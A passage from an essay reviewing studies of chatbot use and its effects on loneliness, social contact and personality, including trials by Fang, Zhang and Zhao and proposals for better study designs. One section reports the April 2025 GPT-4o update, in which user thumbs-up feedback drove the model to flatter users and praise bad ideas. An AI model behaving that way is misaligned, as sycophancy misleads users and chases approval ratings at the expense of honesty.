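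Whether mutual influence becomes a runaway loop depends on how much of its own paranoia each speaker carries over from one message to the next. Suppose the user's paranoia rises by 1 point. By these coefficients, the chatbot's rises by 0.45 in response, which adds about 0.17 to the user's (0.45 × 0.37). The disturbance gradually dies away if each speaker carries over half of its own paranoia, but grows if each carries over seven tenths, with the threshold at about six tenths.

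The chatbot's half of the mechanism is easier to believe, since the simulation at least tested a real model's replies. For the human half, Cheng's experiments found that people felt more in the right after one sycophantic conversation about a quarrel. The spiral personas that Adele Lopez described also suggest that some people will follow a chatbot's ideas for months. A better test would measure both halves in the same real conversations. Researchers could follow volunteers for several weeks, rate the suspicion in each message from either side, and ask people separately what they believe, since users may type things to a chatbot that they don't fully mean.

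### The update that flattered everyone

In both of these accounts, a user influences their own chatbot. Users can also influence one another's chatbots through the developer, as they seem to have done in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. *Personality and Persuasion*, an article in the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, describes how a supposedly minor change made the model flatter users so much that social media filled with examples of it calling terrible ideas genius. OpenAI called the result a mistake and said it had, at least in part, overreacted to user feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons after each chat. It said it had not meant to manipulate anyone's feelings, and it began to withdraw the update.

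If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was a feedback loop between the developer and all its users at once, so even people who had never rated a reply got a more flattering assistant. Users' ratings of single replies had pushed the model towards flattery, but they then objected to its overall character, which pushed it back.

The episode shows how quickly an assistant's default character can change, but it provides no measurements of its users. A few days of flattery would be unlikely to change a personality trait. If such an update had stayed in place for a year, it might have made users' personalities more different from one another, even though everyone received the same update, because the assistant would have approved of cautious users' choices as well as risk-takers' choices.

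Updates are particularly hard on people in long relationships. One of Pang and colleagues' participants said that after an update, it was as if a customer service representative had replaced her lover. Updates also make long studies hard to interpret. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, that companies continually change their models, hidden instructions and memory features, which makes results hard to replicate. A six-month trial might start with one assistant and end with another. Researchers would need to record each change and, if possible, keep the version fixed.

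### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the loop model, an assistant has more influence over users who lose human company. Whether chatbots reduce users' contact with other people therefore matters, even though loneliness is not one of the Big Five personality traits.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured feelings and behaviour rather than personality traits: loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

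Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The random assignments made small differences. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. People assigned either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text, but this advantage faded among the heaviest users. The voice comparison is imperfect because it controls for time spent, which the voices themselves increased (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). People who talk to a voice for five minutes may differ from people who type for that long.

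The result that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and had more problematic use. However, the participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may not have caused these differences. They averaged about five minutes a day, and one person averaged nearly 28.

Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest explanation, that lonely people used the chatbot more and stayed lonely. But something that happened during the study could still have affected both loneliness and chatbot use. A woman whose closest friend moves abroad in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth, and she may also talk to ChatGPT more. In the data, it would look as if the chatting had made her lonelier. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in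 *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, also caution that these findings don't establish causation, and call for independent studies that follow people for longer.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another trial, with 20 daily sessions, that varied the chatbot's tendency to seek a relationship with the user. It used a technique that turns a tendency inside a model up or down. The trial also randomly assigned people to a personalised or an unpersonalised version, which is the comparison needed to study adaptation. Zhao and colleagues cite both this trial and Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study as finding limited evidence of changes in well-being.

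### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer but did not run an experiment. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented or famous characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The surveys covered users' well-being, how intensively they used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

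Zhang and colleagues describe different kinds of engagement as reinforcing one another. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely a year later to use them for companionship and to confide in them. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who mentioned companionship when describing the relationship rose from 173 to 217.

This is good evidence that the habit persists, but not that it escalates. Someone whose use was 1 SD more intensive than average at the start was, other things being equal, only 0.43 SD above average a year later. For someone who also used the chatbots mainly for companionship, the estimate was 0.83 SD, still below the starting 1 SD. Heavy users tended to stay above average but move closer to it, as one would expect from regression to the mean alone. Confiding in a chatbot at the start did not clearly predict more intensive use later.

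People who remained heavily engaged had lower well-being after a year, and most of the link was statistically explained by their spending less time with other people in person. But Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside later engagement and well-being. The same pattern would appear if unhappy people had withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot instead. The estimated effect was also tiny. Each standard deviation of intensity at the start was associated, through continued use, with about 0.03 standard deviations less well-being.

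### Taking the assistant away

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment on established users by paying them to stop using AI assistants. In 2026 they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to go without AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had used ChatGPT on another device. The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group.

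| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | −0.16 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD (could be chance) |
| Mood and general well-being | No clear effect |
| Time spent working | No clear effect |

Like the other trials, this one measured feelings and behaviour but not personality traits. About 8% of participants mentioned turning to people when they would otherwise have asked an AI assistant, for example by asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. A larger group, 42%, saw little or no change in their social lives.

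The effects are small and somewhat uncertain. Participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to see more of their friends, or deliberately tried to. Participants reported all the social outcomes themselves. About 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a bonus of $80 instead of about $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to account for this difference and got similar results. The sample included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, who may need it less than others do.

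Still, because participants in this trial were randomly assigned to stop or keep using an assistant, it is fair to conclude that ordinary use makes people like these a little lonelier. At least part of the link between AI use and loneliness therefore comes from the use itself, which Fang and colleagues' trial could not show.

Part of the link between heavy use and loneliness in Fang and colleagues' trial probably came from lonely people choosing to chat more. If hours of chatting were the main cause of loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping, but the benefit was unrelated to how long people had used AI each day. It was larger for those who had had an account for longer. This pattern fits the idea that people gradually stop asking one another for help. However, people estimated their own daily use, and rough estimates can hide a real relationship.

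These results can be reconciled with experiments in which companion chatbots made people feel less lonely. A conversation with a chatbot may comfort a lonely person in the moment, while months of turning to it instead of to neighbours may leave that person with fewer neighbours to turn to. The review by Li, Geng and colleagues found only emerging evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness in the long term.

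The rise in in-person contact is the most interesting result in the table for the loop model. It suggests that assistants modestly reduce contact with other people, even among users who mainly want help with their work. The trial doesn't show that this lost contact affected their personalities.

### The missing trait measurements

Fang, Zhang and Zhao and their colleagues all surveyed people at least twice, weeks or months apart, but none of the three teams measured change in the Big Five. This gap is typical of the field, and in their 2026 review of personality and AI, Matthews and Bliuc conclude that research on how individual differences develop, and how easily they change, is lacking. They call for studies that follow both children and adults over time. They also expect some newer characteristics, such as someone's online persona, to change more easily than the Big Five. A long study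 should therefore measure both, because a change in online persona could easily be mistaken for a change in personality.

Adding a Big Five questionnaire to Zhao and colleagues' trial would have been easy, but it probably wouldn't have detected any amplification. Under the loop model's invented figures, nine tenths of any amplification would remain after two weeks without an assistant, so the two groups' scores would be almost the same.

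The analysis would also have to differ from the usual one. Since opposite changes cancel out in a group's average, researchers would instead fit a line to each group:

later score = a + b × first score

and subtract the control group's slope b from the users' slope. A positive difference means that the assistant amplifies, and a negative one means that it moderates. Regression to the mean flattens both lines equally, so it drops out of the comparison.

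Such a trial needs many participants. If scores at the two dates correlate at .8, a trial with 500 people in total at the end could reliably detect a difference in slopes of about 0.15. For someone who started at +1.5 SD, that is a shift of 0.23 SD, more than ten times the usual yearly movement in trait averages. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 2,260 people in each group at the end. Zhang and colleagues kept 37% of their participants for a year, and at that rate the trial would have to start with about 6,100 people in each group.

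Paying people in one of those groups $40 a week to avoid AI would cost about $1,040 each over just half a year, and many would presumably refuse or cheat. Letting everyone keep the assistant and switching off its memory for a random half of them would be much cheaper. An AI company could do this more easily than a university because it already has the users and controls the memory setting, but outside researchers would need access to the data before anyone could rely on the result.
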